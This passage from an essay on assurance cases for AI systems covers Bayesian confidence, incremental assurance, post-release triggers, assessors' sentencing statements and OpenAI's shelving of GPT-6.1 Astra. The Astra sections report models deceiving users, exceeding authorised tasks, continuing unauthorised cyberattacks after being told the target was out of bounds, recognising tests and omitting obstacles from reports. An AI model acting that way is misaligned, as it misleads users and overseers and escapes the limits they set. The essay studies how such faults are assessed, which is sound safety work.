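The argument suits the small program better than the assistant. Hardly anyone could be 90% confident that a language model has no fault that would ever make it report falsely, and the assistant's target allows a few false reports. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a variant that treats a system as good enough if its chance of failure is tiny. This variant might work for a narrow claim, such as that the assistant never deletes files outside the user's project, but the developer would still need strong reasons for the starting confidence.

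The record must also describe the system that people will use. An updated model may have a different failure rate, so the developer cannot add its sessions to the old total. If confidence in the new version is only 70% and none of the old record applies, the guaranteed figure drops to 70%. A new tool can create new ways to fail. A change in users matters too, because q is a chance per use under particular conditions, and attackers look for the inputs most likely to cause a failure.

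Finally, users may overlook an omitted obstacle, so ten thousand sessions without a complaint are not ten thousand truthful reports.

A long record of safe operation can also discourage people from looking for faults. Diemert and colleagues recall the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan. The investigation found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. Conservative Bayesian inference would not have justified that assumption, because the method requires an independent reason for confidence as well as the record.

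### Building confidence in stages

Developers rarely have all the evidence when they have to make a decision. Diemert and colleagues therefore propose **incremental assurance**. The assurance case includes evidence that does not exist yet, marked as unavailable, and a rule for how much confidence that evidence would add. Their simplest example is a sorting routine that might contain a defect. Code inspection and tests together give moderate confidence that the routine has no defect, and a formal proof would raise that confidence to high.

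Their main example comes from experience with an air traffic control system that Raytheon Canada built for Nav Canada, which runs the country's air navigation. Controllers give each aircraft a code, which the software uses to identify it. If two aircraft in the same airspace have the same code, a controller's screen could show one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The claim is that no duplicate lasts longer than a set number of seconds. One defeater is that an aircraft may arrive from another airspace with a code already in use.

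The answer to this defeater is that the system detects the duplicate and people resolve it in time. Software tests, simulations and past field data support the claim about detection. Reviewers may doubt, however, that the simulations covered a wide enough range of conditions. The engineers based the simulations on real operations, but nobody has yet analysed whether they cover all the identified hazardous situations. Two rules apply:

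- Without the coverage analysis, confidence that the simulations were broad enough is low at best.
- With it, that confidence is high.

The low rating limits confidence in the claims above it in the argument, so the engineers cannot yet have high confidence that they have dealt with duplicates from arriving aircraft. Completing the analysis would remove this obstacle but leave two others. The simulation may not match the real system, and nobody has yet argued that controllers and pilots resolve duplicates quickly enough.

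The method's main benefit is that it lets an author write the rules before seeing the results, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that a missing study was unimportant. But Diemert and colleagues do not define "low" or "high" numerically, and they let the author decide how much residual doubt a rule allows. An author who wants to release a product could write lenient rules, so outsiders should review the rules before the evidence arrives.

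For the coding assistant, the rules could tie each level of confidence to a stage of release. Staged tests alone might justify a trial with a few hundred customers whose sessions are all audited. Audits of real work could then justify a wider release, and a separate rule would specify which findings would end the trial.

### What should reopen a case after release

New evidence can also lower confidence. Diemert and colleagues allow for counter-evidence, such as a field report of misbehaviour that makes a defeater more credible. The case can include a rule for the effect of such evidence, and developers should ideally write these rules as measurable limits.

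The assistant's case already contains one such limit, because its 5% target depends on how common long sessions are. If s is their share of use, the limits of 3% for short sessions and 15% for long ones give an overall limit of

3% × (1 − s) + 15% × s = 3% + 12% × s.

This reaches 5% when one session in six is long. If customers start using the assistant for longer jobs, the argument can fail even if the model has not changed and nobody has reported a false statement. The developer can easily track the share of long sessions and reopen the case before the share reaches one in six.

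| Event after release | Part of the case to reopen |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Test results and operating records from the old version |
| The assistant gets a new tool | The list of ways it can misreport, and the completeness of the logs |
| Long sessions approach one in six | The calculation of the overall rate |
| A user finds a false report that auditors missed | Every result that depends on the auditors' ability to spot one |

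The last event is more serious than one extra false report, because it may mean that earlier audits missed others. The developer should check how the auditors overlooked it before deciding whether the 5% limit still holds. Updates are the most frequent event in the table, and they make it hard to apply Bishop's encouraging result about repairs, because retraining a model to fix one fault may make it worse at something else. Engineers who replace an aircraft's battery can usually tell which other parts the change affects.

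### The sentencing statement

Bloomfield and Rushby want the assessors to end their review with a **sentencing statement**, which gives their decision and the reasons for it, much as a judge does. The assessors may find the system adequately safe, find it unsafe, or say that the case is insufficient for a judgement. The third option keeps assessors from treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety or danger.

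In the proposed form, the assessors then declare that they

- understand the context of the decision and how much depends on it;
- understand the system;
- can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim;
- have judged whether the evidence is sufficient;
- have actively explored doubts;
- have identified what evidence could disprove the claim;
- have considered biases and fallacies.

The assessors are supposed to probe the case, raise defeaters of their own and investigate particular parts in depth, rather than repeat the developer's work. Someone could still sign all seven declarations without doing these things, so each declaration needs a specific answer. For the assistant, the sixth answer might be that more than 30 false reports in a random audit of 200 long sessions would overturn the judgement. With an answer like this, the developer also knows when to reopen the case.

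The people who make the final decision may have little technical background. Barrett and colleagues recommend presenting confidence levels to executives visually rather than in text where possible. The Clarissa/ASCE tool, for example, can colour each part of an argument by its confidence level. An executive can use the colours to find a weak branch, but a written statement is still necessary to record who accepted which doubts.

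### OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra, although it did not present its decision in the language of assurance cases. The claims at issue were that the model stays within the limits its users set and that it reports truthfully what it has done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published for the previous model on 3 September, had already covered both concerns in sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users.

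Internal tests produced counterexamples to both claims. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Mint adds that it sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe. In assurance terms, these are rebutting defeaters that investigation sustained. OpenAI could have narrowed the claims or accepted the risk, but on 28 September it said it had shelved the October release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

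The faults are harder to fix because they came with an improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to stop before finishing a task, a problem known as "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is hard to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. The developer therefore has to check any repair against both claims and against the model's usefulness.

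Outside tests had already raised the doubt about scope for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on simulated cybersecurity tasks. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unauthorised attack on a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs it continued after being told that the target was out of bounds. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that the model's awareness of the simulation might have affected the results. These are good reasons not to treat 29.2% as the rate in real use, but they don't remove the doubt.

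OpenAI said publicly that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but in the remarks Rai quotes, Jain did not say what the bar was. OpenAI evidently judged the model partly against its predecessor, and Bloomfield and Rushby list "no worse than the old one" among the claims a case can make. Such a claim is easier to test than a claim of absolute safety, but a new model can satisfy it while keeping the old model's faults.

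The company's grades of "High" and "Critical" do not fill this gap because they describe what a model can do. A grade of "Critical" for cybersecurity means that strong safeguards are necessary, but it doesn't indicate how confident OpenAI is that they work. A developer could instead grade the remaining risk, as "very low" for example. This would be closer to what a decision requires, but readers might disagree about what the phrase means, as officials once did about "fair chance". The developer would need to state the probability and size of harm that each grade covers, and which doubts it accepted when assigning the grade.

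OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking their internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as meant for complex professional work. According to OpenAI documentation quoted by thezvi, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising tests. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models recognise them more often. That may be right, but Hsu and Arnesen found that recognition can also make a model look worse.

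The new model's greater tendency to omit known obstacles is harder to explain away because it concerns honest reporting, one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. OpenAI disclosed the problem and released the model anyway, in effect accepting a known fault. This may be defensible if the omissions are rare or do little harm. To judge the decision, an assessor would need to know how often the omissions occur in real work, how much they harm users, and how much worse they would have to become before OpenAI withheld the model.
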